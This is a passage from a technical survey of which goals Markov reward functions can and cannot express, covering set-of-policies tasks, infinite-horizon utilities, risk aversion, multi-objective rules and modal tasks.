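To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, using 200 sets per data point. They varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies, and how much those policies differed from one another. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and fixed transition probabilities drawn at random, and each set contained two policies.

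In nearly all settings, the algorithm found no reward for at least some of the sets. It succeeded more often when the acceptable policies didn't have to tie. The share of expressible sets fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in them became less alike. We would expect the second trend from the one-change-at-a-time test, because policies that differ in many states need more acceptable policies to link them. Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose. Random sets of policies are also a poor sample of the tasks people want done, so a designer can't use these shares to estimate how often no reward will express a real task.

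The second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward the algorithm designed. It used a well-known textbook grid, four squares by three, with a wall, a goal and a fire. On each move, the agent had a 0.35 chance of slipping and moving at right angles to the direction it had chosen. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Under them, an agent next to the fire chose moves at right angles to the direct route and relied on slips to make progress.

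The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates from experience how good each action is in each state. It trained for 250 episodes of ten steps each, and Abel and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs. With the designed reward, it quickly learned one of the acceptable policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, its final policy matched the acceptable policies slightly less well. This comparison favours the designed reward, because Abel and colleagues measured success by similarity to the policies that reward was built to produce. The results show that an agent can learn from the designed reward in a small grid. But the designer must already know the transition probabilities and the right policies to construct that reward, and could instead program one of those policies directly.

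### Several rewards with thresholds

Later work has looked for other ways to express the tasks that a single reward cannot. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, uses several rewards at once and accepts a policy if the expected total of each reward reaches its threshold. Two rewards are enough in the two-state example. Action $a$ earns 0 of both, while $b$ earns 1 of the first and −1 of the second. The first total must be at least 2 and the second at least −8, so the discounted number of uses of $b$ must be between 2 and 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, this number is about 4.74 for $ab$ and 5.26 for $ba$, which pass, and 0 for $aa$ and 10 for $bb$, which fail.

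Miura proves that such a combination exists for every set of deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy has exactly the same expected visits as an unacceptable one. The proof treats each policy's expected visits as the coordinates of a point. A reward with a threshold defines a flat boundary through the space, and the points on one side meet the threshold. Deterministic policies are at the corners of the region of possible points, so each unacceptable policy can be cut off by its own boundary. This may require as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, and Miura does not give an algorithm for finding them.

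The guarantee doesn't extend to policies that choose at random. If Bob tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between $a$ and $b$, he uses $b$ 5 times in expectation and meets both thresholds, though he takes both actions in both states. No thresholds that both $ab$ and $ba$ meet would exclude this policy, because its expected visits are the average of theirs.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares many ways of stating an objective, using the two-state ordering as one of its test cases. Reward machines can express that ordering, and so can linear temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "the agent eventually reaches state A". But when both the environment and the policies are deterministic, each policy either satisfies a formula in this logic or doesn't, so a formula can't rank three policies as best, middling and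 worst. Markov rewards can do this in some of the same environments.

### Should a ranking of policies count as a goal?

Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by behaviour. They point to another example from the 2021 paper, in which the agent never leaves the first of two states. The only acceptable policy takes $b$ in the first state and $a$ in the second. The policy $bb$ is unacceptable, even though it differs only in the state the agent never reaches and so produces the same history. No reward can separate the two policies, but it is hard to see why anyone would want to. Bowling and colleagues rule out such cases by deriving preferences between policies from preferences over the histories they produce.

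Part of the "same direction" example has this weakness. If Bob always starts in the same square and never slips, Alice can reward him for continuing along any of the four straight lines from that square, so that every zigzag is worse. The task still counts as inexpressible, but only because a policy that always goes left has the same value as one that would turn upwards in a square Bob never visits.

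The objection does not apply to the main two-state example, where the four policies produce four different histories. Bowling and colleagues say the failure in that example occurs because the preferences violate temporal indifference: the best action in one state depends on what the agent did in the other. They add that Abel and others showed in 2022 how to construct states that resolve this failure.

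They also object that if a goal is defined as a policy, it already specifies the right action in every state, so the agent needs little intelligence to carry it out. On their account, a goal is a preference over histories that exists before anyone specifies an environment, and the agent must work out which behaviour serves that goal in the environment it faces.

The example with the two buildings supports them, because a single reward for being in the left room would work in both buildings, even though someone who wants Bob in that room would ask for different actions in each. The conflict arises only because Alice stated her goal as a list of actions. A designer can avoid it by starting with preferences over histories, working out how they rank the policies in a given environment, and then running the search.

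## Handling histories that never end

Armstrong's construction worked for the parcel in the locker because the interaction ended after a known step, by which point the rewards added up to the expected utility of the agent's full history. An endless history has no such step. The agent receives each reward after finitely many steps, so even a reward with a complete memory depends only on a finite beginning of the history. After $n$ steps the rewards add up to $S_n$, and the total is the limit of $S_1, S_2, S_3, \ldots$ A sum of rewards can therefore represent a utility function on endless histories only if numbers computed from longer and longer beginnings of each history converge to its utility, which a complete memory doesn't guarantee.

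### When the distant future stops mattering

Going from rewards to utilities is still easy if the rewards are bounded and the discount factor is a fixed number below 1. *Utility versus Reward function* defines the utility of a world as the discounted sum of the rewards in the agent's history, and Armstrong proves that this utility is bounded and leads to the same choices as the reward function. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, every utility is between −10 and 10. After 50 steps, all the later rewards together can change the total by at most $0.9^{50} \times 10 \approx 0.05$ in either direction.

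For the opposite conversion, Armstrong requires the utility function to have a similar property. A utility function $U$ *asymptotically ignores the future* if, for every history $h_m$ of length $m$ and any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[U\mid h_m]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U\mid h_m]\,\big|<f(m), \qquad f(m)\to 0$$

The same bound $f(m)$ has to work for all histories of that length. The reward is then, up to a constant factor, the finite construction's reward scaled up to cancel the discount:

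$$R(h_k)=\gamma^{-(k-1)}\big(V_0(h_k)-V_0(h_{k-1})\big)$$

As before, $V_0$ is the expected utility if the agent follows a reference policy from then on. After $n$ steps, the only remaining error is the difference in expected utility between following the reference policy and following the agent's own policy from that point. The condition makes this difference approach zero as $n$ grows.

These rewards can be unbounded even when the utility is bounded. In one of Armstrong's examples, with numbers added here, each step $i$ on which the agent chooses action $a$ adds $0.9^i$ to the utility, so the utility never exceeds 9. The reference policy is to choose the other action, $b$, forever. With a discount factor of 0.5, the reward for choosing $a$ at step $k$ has to be $0.9^k/0.5^{k-1}$, which is about 179 at step 10 and about 64,000 at step 20.

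A discount factor of 0.9 would solve this particular problem. But if step $i$ adds $1/i^2$ to the utility instead, the rewards grow without limit for every fixed discount factor below 1, even though the utility never exceeds 1.65. Another formula for the rewards wouldn't help, because bounded rewards with a fixed discount factor make the influence of the future shrink exponentially, while here the influence of the steps after step $m$ shrinks only about as fast as $1/m$. We can instead use a discount that changes over time, rewarding every $a$ with 1 and weighting step $i$ by $1/i^2$.

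### Always choosing the same action

To show that the construction fails for some utilities, Armstrong considers an agent that gets utility 1 if it chooses $a$ at every step and 0 if it ever chooses $b$. However many times the agent has chosen $a$, its utility still depends on its later choices, because a single $b$ would make it 0. If the reference policy always chooses $b$, then $V_0$ is zero after every history, and so is every reward. The rewards therefore give the agent no reason to choose $a$, although always choosing $a$ would get it utility 1.

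The problem comes from the choice of reference policy. If the reference policy always chooses $a$, then $V_0$ is 1 until the agent first chooses $b$ and 0 from then on. The reward is therefore −1 for the first $b$ and 0 for every other choice. The total reward is 0 if the agent always chooses $a$ and −1 otherwise. These totals are the original utilities minus 1, so they rank histories and gambles in the same way. Computing the reward takes one bit of memory, to record whether the agent has already chosen $b$.

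This reward works without discounting. With a fixed discount factor, the penalty has to grow over time to keep its full weight. If the penalty stayed at 1 and the factor were 0.9, a first $b$ at step 51 would incur a discounted penalty of only about 0.005.

Armstrong correctly states in the summary that some bounded utility functions have no corresponding reward function, but the counterexample shows only that the construction can fail with a badly chosen reference policy. Proving the claim requires a different example.

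### Doing something infinitely often

Suppose a depot robot should never permanently stop checking for new parcels, but may wait any finite time between checks. Let $a$ be a check and $b$ anything else. The utility of a history is 1 if it contains $a$ infinitely often and 0 otherwise. No sum of rewards equals this utility on every history, even if each reward can depend on the whole history so far.

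To prove this, suppose there were such rewards, and let the robot act as follows.

1. It chooses $a$ until the sum of its rewards so far exceeds 2/3. This must happen eventually, because a history that continues with $a$ forever has utility 1, so its sum has to approach 1.
2. It then chooses $b$ until the sum falls below 1/3. This must happen too, because a history that continues with $b$ forever contains only finitely many $a$s, so its sum has to approach 0.
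3. It returns to the first step and repeats the cycle forever.

Every cycle contains at least one $a$, since the sum has to rise from below 1/3 to above 2/3. The resulting history therefore contains $a$ infinitely often, and its rewards should add up to 1. But the sum keeps rising above 2/3 and falling below 1/3, so it never converges, which contradicts the assumption.

Discounting doesn't help, because a discounted reward is still a number that depends on the history so far. Changing the zero or unit of the utilities would only move the two thresholds.

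If infinite totals are allowed, a possible way around the proof is to give every $a$ a reward of 1 without discounting, but this does not match the original preference. The total is infinite exactly when the robot chooses $a$ infinitely often, but the reward also ranks ten checks above nine, whereas the original preference is indifferent between them. It also mishandles gambles, because a 1% chance of an infinite total and the certainty of one both have infinite expected value. According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), the standard approach treats all such prospects as equivalent.

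A theorem by René Baire, which *A game characterizing Baire class 1 functions* (2017) uses in a proof, leads to the same conclusion. A utility function is continuous at a history if a long enough beginning of that history fixes the utility of all its continuations to within any margin we choose. The total of a reward function is a limit of sums that each depend on a finite beginning, and Baire's theorem implies that such a limit is continuous at some history. The robot's utility is continuous nowhere, because every beginning has some continuations worth 1 and others worth 0.

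Numbers attached to single steps can still express the robot's goal if we combine them differently. *Probabilistic Systems with LimSup and LimInf Objectives* (2008) describes an objective that assigns each history the largest reward that occurs in it infinitely often. With a reward of 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, this gives exactly the robot's utility. *Games characterizing limsup functions and Baire class 1 functions* (Elekes, Flesch and colleagues, 2020) studies the general case, where the number at each step may depend on the whole past.

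Goals like the robot's are common in computer science. They are omega-regular objectives, which are conditions on endless histories that a finite automaton can monitor. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) reports that they are increasingly used in reinforcement learning. As *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out, they concern long-term behaviour, so how often an agent collects reward doesn't matter.

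Researchers can still train agents on these goals with ordinary rewards, because training only requires that the policy that maximises reward also be best for the goal. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) describes a method in which each step that counts towards the goal has a small probability $1-\zeta$ of ending the task in success. A robot that makes $n$ checks succeeds with probability $1-\zeta^n$, and one that never stops checking is certain to succeed. In a given finite environment, if $\zeta$ is close enough to 1, any policy that maximises this reward is also optimal for the original goal. The method still assigns the wrong values to other histories. With $\zeta = 0.99$, for example, a robot that makes ten checks and then stops gets about 0.1 instead of 0.

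Another approach replaces the sum with the long-run average reward per step. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that Markov rewards can't preserve the optimal policies for every omega-regular goal, even with averaging, but that reward machines can. One of its examples is the goal of visiting a petrol station exactly once, for which the machine must record whether the agent has already been there.

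### When waiting always pays

The robot's goal has no additive reward, but it does have a best policy, which is to check at every step. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* gives an example that has an additive reward but no best policy. The agent gets utility $1 - 1/n$ if it first chooses $b$ at step $n$, and 0 if it never does. Choosing $b$ at step 2 gives 1/2, and waiting until step 100 gives 0.99. A reward of $1 - 1/n$ for the first $b$ and 0 for everything else represents this utility. No policy is best, because first choosing $b$ one step later always gives more utility.

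Mennen's agent compares actions by the highest utility it can still get arbitrarily close to after taking them. At step $k$, choosing $b$ gives a utility of $1 - 1/k$, while choosing $a$ lets the agent get arbitrarily close to 1 later. The agent therefore chooses $a$ at every step and ends up with a utility of 0.

*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) contains a case where the wish to wait seems more natural. An agent earns 1 for every $a$ and 0 for every $b$, with discounting, but its first priority is to choose $b$ infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.9, it can bring its total as close to 10 as it likes by postponing its $b$s and spacing them out. It can never reach 10, because every $b$ lowers the total, and postponing the $b$s further always raises it.

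To rule out such cases, Mennen assumes that utility is continuous. If action sequences converge to a limit, meaning that the action at each step eventually stops changing, then their utilities must converge to the utility of the limit. The waiting example violates this condition. As $n$ grows, the sequences that first choose $b$ at step $n$ converge to the sequence that never chooses $b$. Their utilities approach 1, but the limit has utility 0.

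If utility is continuous and there are finitely many actions and observations, some policy achieves the highest possible expected utility. To see why, take an infinite list of policies whose expected utilities approach the least upper bound over all policies. Infinitely many of them agree on the first action. Among those, infinitely many agree on what to do after each possible first observation, and so on. The agreed actions form a policy to which some of the listed policies converge, so by continuity its expected utility equals that bound. Mennen proves that if utility is also bounded, an agent that chooses one step at a time by the rule above ends up with such an optimal policy.

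The same assumptions guarantee an additive reward. If there are finitely many actions and observations, a continuous utility on histories always asymptotically ignores the future, so Armstrong's construction applies. But continuity isn't necessary for a best policy or for an additive reward, as the examples show:

| Utility of an endless sequence of $a$s and $b$s | Continuous? | Is there a best policy? | Is there an additive reward? |
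|---|---|---|---|
| The discounted number of $a$s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 for always choosing $a$, otherwise 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $1 - 1/n$ for first choosing $b$ at step $n$, 0 for never | No | No | Yes |
| 1 for choosing $a$ infinitely often, otherwise 0 | No | Yes | No |

For anyone who rejects the continuity condition, Mennen suggests settling for slightly less than the best. On the first step, the agent picks a tiny number $\varepsilon$ and a policy whose expected utility is within $\varepsilon$ of the limit, and follows that policy forever. In the waiting example with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it could plan to choose $b$ at step 101. The agent must commit to this plan, because waiting will still look better at step 101.

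### Beliefs that run out

Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter use a similar continuity condition in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* to give AIXI a general utility function. They also have to deal with histories after which AIXI's probabilities for the next perception add up to less than 1. This happens because AIXI predicts its perceptions with programs, some of which produce a few perceptions and then nothing more, and no algorithm can identify all of these programs to exclude them.

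The usual interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. Histories can then be finite, so the utility function has to cover finite histories too. Wyeth and Hutter think it equally natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance. Under this interpretation, the history continues, but some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped predicting how. The agent's beliefs are then compatible with many probability distributions, each dividing the missing probability differently among the possible continuations.

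Wyeth and Hutter evaluate policies under this second reading with the Choquet integral, a substitute for expected value when probabilities are incomplete. For a utility $u$ that is never negative and beliefs $\nu$, it is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\,db$$

where $\nu(u \ge b)$ is the probability that the beliefs guarantee to utilities of at least $b$. Missing probability counts towards a threshold $b$ only if every possible continuation reaches it. In effect, the integral assigns all the missing probability to the worst continuations and then takes an ordinary expected value. When no probability is missing, it is the ordinary expected value.

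One of their examples is a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction stops before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. A safe agent that always chooses action 1 gets $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \cdots = 1$. If a risky agent always chooses action 2, its probability of still being there to collect the reward at step $t$ is also $2^{-t}$, so its value is

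$$2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\cdots\right)=\tfrac23$$

This calculation treats stopping as death, with no rewards afterwards. Wyeth and Hutter note that the risky policy has a higher value under the Choquet integral, because 0 is not a possible reward in this environment. Even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, which guarantees a total of 1. The risky agent also gets an extra 1 at each step it survives, which adds $1/4 + 1/16 + \cdots = 1/3$. Its value is therefore 4/3, which is now higher than the safe agent's. A third method, Solomonoff normalisation, roughly speaking, ignores programs that have stopped predicting and scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The risky agent then expects a reward of 2 at every step, so its value is 2.

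The zero point of the rewards also matters under the death reading. If we subtract 2 from every reward in the example, action 1 earns −1 and action 2 earns 0. The safe policy is then worth −1 and the risky one 0, so the agent prefers the policy that will probably kill it. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards. Under the ignorance reading, the subtraction lowers both values by 2, so their order stays the same. When all possible rewards are at least 0 and include 0 itself, the Choquet integral equals the standard value, because the worst that can follow is a reward of 0 forever.

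Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function. They also examine how well a computer can approximate the values. AIXI is uncomputable, but some quantities are lower semicomputable, which means that a program can produce increasing lower bounds that converge to the true value, although it can't determine how close they are. If the utility of infinite histories is never negative and is lower semicomputable, then the highest achievable Choquet value is lower semicomputable too. This isn't guaranteed under the death reading if finite histories may have arbitrary utilities. The probability of dying at a particular moment is the probability of getting that far minus the probability of going further, and lower bounds on two quantities don't give a lower bound on their difference.

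The computability theorem describes every lower semicomputable utility as continuous, but the waiting example is an exception. Its utility is lower semicomputable because a program can estimate it as 0 until the first $b$ appears and then give the correct value. A computer can approximate the best achievable value in this case too, but no policy attains it.

Additive rewards can represent any continuous utility function if the reward at each step can depend on the whole history so far. When each reward is the change in utility, as in the finite construction, continuity ensures that the sum of the rewards over an endless history converges to its utility, apart from a constant.

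### Utilities without an upper limit

Continuity also keeps utilities bounded when there are finitely many actions and observations. Without a bound, expected utilities may not exist. Suppose the $j$th possible environment has probability $2^{-j}$ and utility $2^j$. Each environment then contributes 1 to the expected utility, so the sum is infinite. Peter de Blanc (2007) showed in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that making the probabilities shrink faster does not solve this problem for an agent that takes every computable environment seriously.

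The agent in de Blanc's theorem gives every computable hypothesis that fits its observations a positive probability, and some positive computable function bounds these probabilities from below. The proof uses a sequence $B(j)$, the largest output that any of the first $j$ programs produces on a given input. No computable function stays above this sequence forever. If the utility function is computable and unbounded, then for each $B(j)$ de Blanc constructs a hypothesis under which the utility is at least $B(j)$ in absolute value. The lower bound on the probabilities is computable, so it can't shrink fast enough to offset the growth of these utilities. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore contribute at least 1 in absolute value to the expected utility, and the sum can't converge. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

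*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* extends the argument to agents that interact with their environment over time, except that if utility is unbounded only above, a policy's expected utility may be infinite instead of undefined. De Blanc lists several ways out:

- Utility could depend on something other than perceptions, though the expected values might still diverge.
- The agent could consider fewer environments.
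- Utility could be uncomputable. For example, if the utility of a sequence of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected utility.
- Utility could be bounded, which de Blanc considers perhaps the simplest solution.

Bounded rewards with a fixed discount factor below 1 are safe because their totals are bounded. Undiscounted rewards and rewards that grow without limit are safe only if something else keeps their totals bounded, as in Armstrong's construction.

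Many decision theorists have concluded that unbounded utilities are irrational, according to *Evaluating the Infinite*. Others keep them and rank gambles without giving each one an expected value. The paper instead uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes, so that a 1% chance of an infinite prize is worth exactly a hundredth of the prize. But any positive real chance of such a prize then beats every gamble whose possible prizes are all finite, which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom.

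## Recognising preferences that no single reward expresses

The depot robot that must never stop checking for parcels has no additive reward because its goal depends on an endless future. A single reward also cannot express some other preferences, even when every history is short. Skalse and Abate prove this for three kinds of task, each of which fails for a different reason. A risk-averse agent has a utility function over histories, but it is not additive. If an agent puts safety strictly before deliveries, no utility function over histories has expected values that match its choices. An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" concerns options that the agent may never use, and its history does not record unused options.

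### Aversion to risk

Suppose one policy reliably earns a total reward of 5, while another earns 11 or 0 with equal probability. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent prefers the gamble, because its expected total is 5.5. Many people would take the 5. Economists describe such caution with a concave utility function, in which each extra unit of reward adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of total reward, the certain 5 has a utility of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and the gamble has an expected utility of $\tfrac12\sqrt{11} \approx 1.66$.

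This agent has a utility function over histories, namely the square root of the total reward. In decision theory that would be enough. In reinforcement learning, we still need a second Markov reward whose returns equal those square roots, and Skalse and Abate prove that there isn't one. Their theorem concerns two Markov rewards with the same fixed discount factor of at least 0.5. If both rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, their returns satisfy

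$$G_1 = b\,G_2 + a, \qquad b > 0$$

The square root preserves the order of returns but does not have this form. Neither do the logarithmic, exponential and quadratic functions that economists use to model risk aversion.

For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and three transitions have rewards of 0, 1/3 and 1. A history that alternates between rewards of 0 and 1, starting with 0, has a return of $1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + \cdots = 2/3$. So does a history with a reward of 1/3 at every step. Any other reward function with the same ranking must preserve this tie. If we fix its zero and unit by again assigning 0 and 1 to the first and third transitions, the alternating history still has a return of 2/3, so the second transition must again have a reward of 1/3. A discount factor of at least 0.5 guarantees a tie like this for every intermediate reward.

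Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem requires a discount factor that high, but it does require some lower limit. With a factor of 0.1 and rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the first step at which two histories differ determines which is better. Changing 0.5 to 0.4 leaves every comparison the same, but the new returns don't fit the formula.

The square root also violates memorylessness. An agent that has earned nothing so far prefers the certain 5. If it has already earned 20, the certain 5 gives it $\sqrt{25} = 5$, while the gamble gives it $\tfrac12(\sqrt{31} + \sqrt{20}) \approx 5.02$, so it gambles. Exponential utility behaves differently when there is no discounting. If $u = 1 - e^{-\alpha G}$, where $G$ is the undiscounted total, then

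$$u(t \cdot h) = \big(1 - e^{-\alpha r(t)}\big) + e^{-\alpha r(t)}\,u(h)$$

This is a Markov reward with a discount that depends on the transition. For example, with $\alpha = 0.1$, a reward of 5 becomes a reward of 0.39 with a discount factor of 0.61. A variable discount can therefore express one kind of risk aversion, in which the agent's caution does not depend on what it has already earned.

A square-root utility becomes additive if the state stores the accumulated reward and the agent receives the change in utility at each step. Earning 5 then gives a reward of 2.24 at the start but only 0.53 after a total of 20. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, study agents that imitate an expert. They prove that a policy that sees only the state and the time step can fail to match the expert's attitude to risk, even in a three-step task. A policy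 that also sees the accumulated reward can reproduce the expert's whole distribution of returns, but the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With ten states, four actions and twenty steps, there could be $40^{19}$. If every reward is between 0 and 1, rounding each to the nearest 0.01 leaves about 2,000 totals and shifts the distribution by at most 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 20.

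If an environment's states form a tree, with only one route to each state, the current state already reveals the whole past, so a Markov reward can express any transformation of the return. Skalse and Abate give little weight to this exception because a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to build such a reward, and the same reward would produce different behaviour in any other environment.

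### Strict priorities and worst cases

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives several rewards at each step. Each reward has an expected total under a policy $\pi$, written $J_1(\pi), J_2(\pi)$ and so on, and a rule ranks policies by these totals.

One such rule is lexicographic priority, which compares policies by safety and uses deliveries only to break ties. It violates continuity. Suppose policy X scores 1 for safety and delivers nothing, Y scores 0 and delivers one parcel, and Z scores 0 and delivers nothing. The agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, so continuity requires some gamble between X and Z to be exactly as good as Y. But any gamble with a chance of X is better than Y because its expected safety score is higher, and a gamble with no chance of X is just Z, which is worse than Y.

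Subramani, Williams and colleagues prove in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that no function from policies to real numbers, even one that is not an expected value, represents such an ordering. Policies with the same safety score can differ in their deliveries, so each score would need its own interval of numbers, and these intervals could not overlap. Each interval would then contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are uncountably many possible safety scores and only countably many fractions.

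Another rule, max-min, ranks policies by the lowest of their expected totals. It satisfies continuity but violates independence. In an invented example, a robot serves two villages and has three plans for the day:

| Plan | Parcels to the north village | Parcels to the south village | Lower number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The robot prefers B to A. A fair coin toss between A and C gives each village 5 parcels in expectation, while one between B and C gives them 2 and 7. The robot prefers the toss between A and C, which violates independence because mixing both options with C in this way should not change their order.

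If the robot instead found the lower number for each day and then averaged over days, it would have an ordinary utility function over histories. The coin toss between A and C would score 0, because one village gets nothing whichever way the coin lands. Researchers call this average of utilities the expected scalarised return, and the utility of the averages the scalarised expected return. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. The first suits a patient who undergoes a treatment once and cares about the utility of that one outcome. The second suits a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about its average power consumption and delay.

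Some problems involve more than one timescale, and Mertens and colleagues argue that current methods handle only one at a time. In their example, three workers share three tasks that expose them to a toxin. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day and around 400 in a month. Leaving aside random variation, the most skilled worker receives 17.5 a day from the most toxic task, and the others would receive 28 and 56. Considering only daily harm, it is best to always give this task to the most skilled worker, who would then receive 525 over thirty days, above the monthly threshold. A reward at each step can express the daily harm, but expressing the monthly harm requires a record of each worker's accumulated dose. If long-term harm depends on a worker's average exposure over many months, and the model treats each month as a separate history, no utility function over those histories can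 express that harm.

### Why only weighted sums work

The obvious way to merge several rewards is to add them up with weights. Skalse and Abate prove that if no weighted sum $w_1R_1 + \cdots + w_kR_k$ ranks all policies exactly as the multi-objective rule does, then no other Markov reward with the same states and discount factor does either.

A policy's value under any Markov reward is linear in its expected discounted visits to each state and action. The rule depends only on the totals $J_1, \ldots, J_k$, so a single reward that reproduces the rule must give equal values to policies with equal totals. Any linear function of the visits with this property is also a linear function of the totals.

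No single reward can express a max-min preference unless one of the original rewards has the lowest expected total under every policy. If the robot sends each parcel north with probability $p$, any weighted sum of parcels is linear in $p$, so it is either highest at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$ or the same for every $p$, whereas max-min requires $p = 1/2$. Leaving aside rewards that treat all policies alike, no single reward can express lexicographic priority if two of the original rewards rank policies in ways that are neither the same nor exactly opposite. Nor can a single reward express a preference for maximising deliveries subject to a minimum level of safety, unless the minimum makes no difference or no policy can exceed it.

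Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem on combining the preferences of a group. Suppose each individual has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, the group has one too, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. In reinforcement learning, each reward corresponds to an individual and the single reward corresponds to the group. Skalse and Abate's theorem does not simply follow from Harsanyi's, because his covers finitely many outcomes and all gambles over them, while theirs allows infinitely many histories and considers only the gambles that some policy produces.

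### Objectives with different time preferences

The theorem about weighted sums assumes that all the rewards share a discount factor. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Silviu Pitis shows that even a weighted sum can fail without this assumption. An agent can work or play each day. A day of play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives:

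| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent does the same calculation tomorrow, it will again decide to play for one more day. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

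Pitis proves that no way of combining objectives avoids this problem in general. The proof requires both the individual objectives and their combination to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and dynamic consistency. The combination must also be indifferent whenever every objective is, give each objective some influence, and work for any set of objectives. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combination's value is then $w_1V_1 + w_2V_2$, up to a constant. If we add a step at the start, the future contributes $w_1\gamma_1V_1 + w_2\gamma_2V_2$. For the combination to have its own discount factor $\gamma$, this must equal $\gamma(w_1V_1 + w_2V_2)$ for all futures, which requires $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = \gamma$.

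The agent can avoid this failure by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After one day the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, so working from then on is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.70$, while playing once more first is worth $0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68$. The agent therefore sticks to its plan. In general, this requires adding one number to the state for each objective. With fixed discount factors a clock is enough, because the weights depend only on elapsed time. The failure is much less fundamental than that of max-min, because the sum of the two discounted totals was already a utility function over histories.

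A consistent agent of this kind acts forever on the preferences it had on the first day, so Pitis also proposes a compromise in which current weights gradually replace the old ones. In one example, the agent's tastes change over the first ten days until it prefers to play one day in every ten. Under one setting of the compromise, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the agent's first-day preferences, this plan is worth 3.105, slightly less than the 3.200 for playing once and then working forever.

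### What the agent could have done

Suppose a robot walks through a door into a storeroom and stays there. In one building the door would open again from the inside, and in another it has locked. The robot never tries the handle, so its actions and observations are the same in both. Yet it has obeyed the instruction "always be able to return to the start" only in the first building. Even a utility function over the robot's entire history of actions and observations cannot distinguish the two cases.

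Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary. They formalise these tasks with a reward $R^\Diamond(s, a, \tau)$ that depends on the state, the action and the transition function $\tau$, which gives the probabilities of moving between states. For instance, the reward could be 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the robot cannot get back to the start.

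In a single known environment, $\tau$ is fixed and $R^\Diamond$ becomes an ordinary Markov reward. The designer works out which states are traps and gives them a reward of −1. But no ordinary reward ranks policies correctly in every environment, unless the task does not really depend on $\tau$. This second half of the theorem is true almost by definition, so its importance depends on whether a reward ought to work in every environment. Skalse and Abate think it should, because the point of reinforcement learning is to let an agent pursue a task in an unknown environment.

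They see practical uses for modal tasks. For example, an agent trained in an imperfect simulation may be safer if it avoids both dangerous states and states from which it could quickly reach them. They also sketch a learning method, which they have not implemented. While the agent learns its main task, it separately estimates how well it could return to the start from each state, and the reward for the main task shrinks towards zero as returning becomes impossible. They warn that an agent busy with its main task may explore too little to learn which states are traps.

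A utility function over possible worlds can express modal tasks if a world includes facts about what would have happened. For example, the programs in Mennen's version of AIXI also determine what the robot would have seen if it had tried the handle. Converting such a function into one over histories makes the value of staying in the storeroom depend on how likely the door is to open.

### Is it enough to match the best policy?

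A defender of rewards can reply that all these results use too strict a standard. If a reward only has to make the most preferred behaviour optimal, some reward always does so when that behaviour is a deterministic policy based on the current state.

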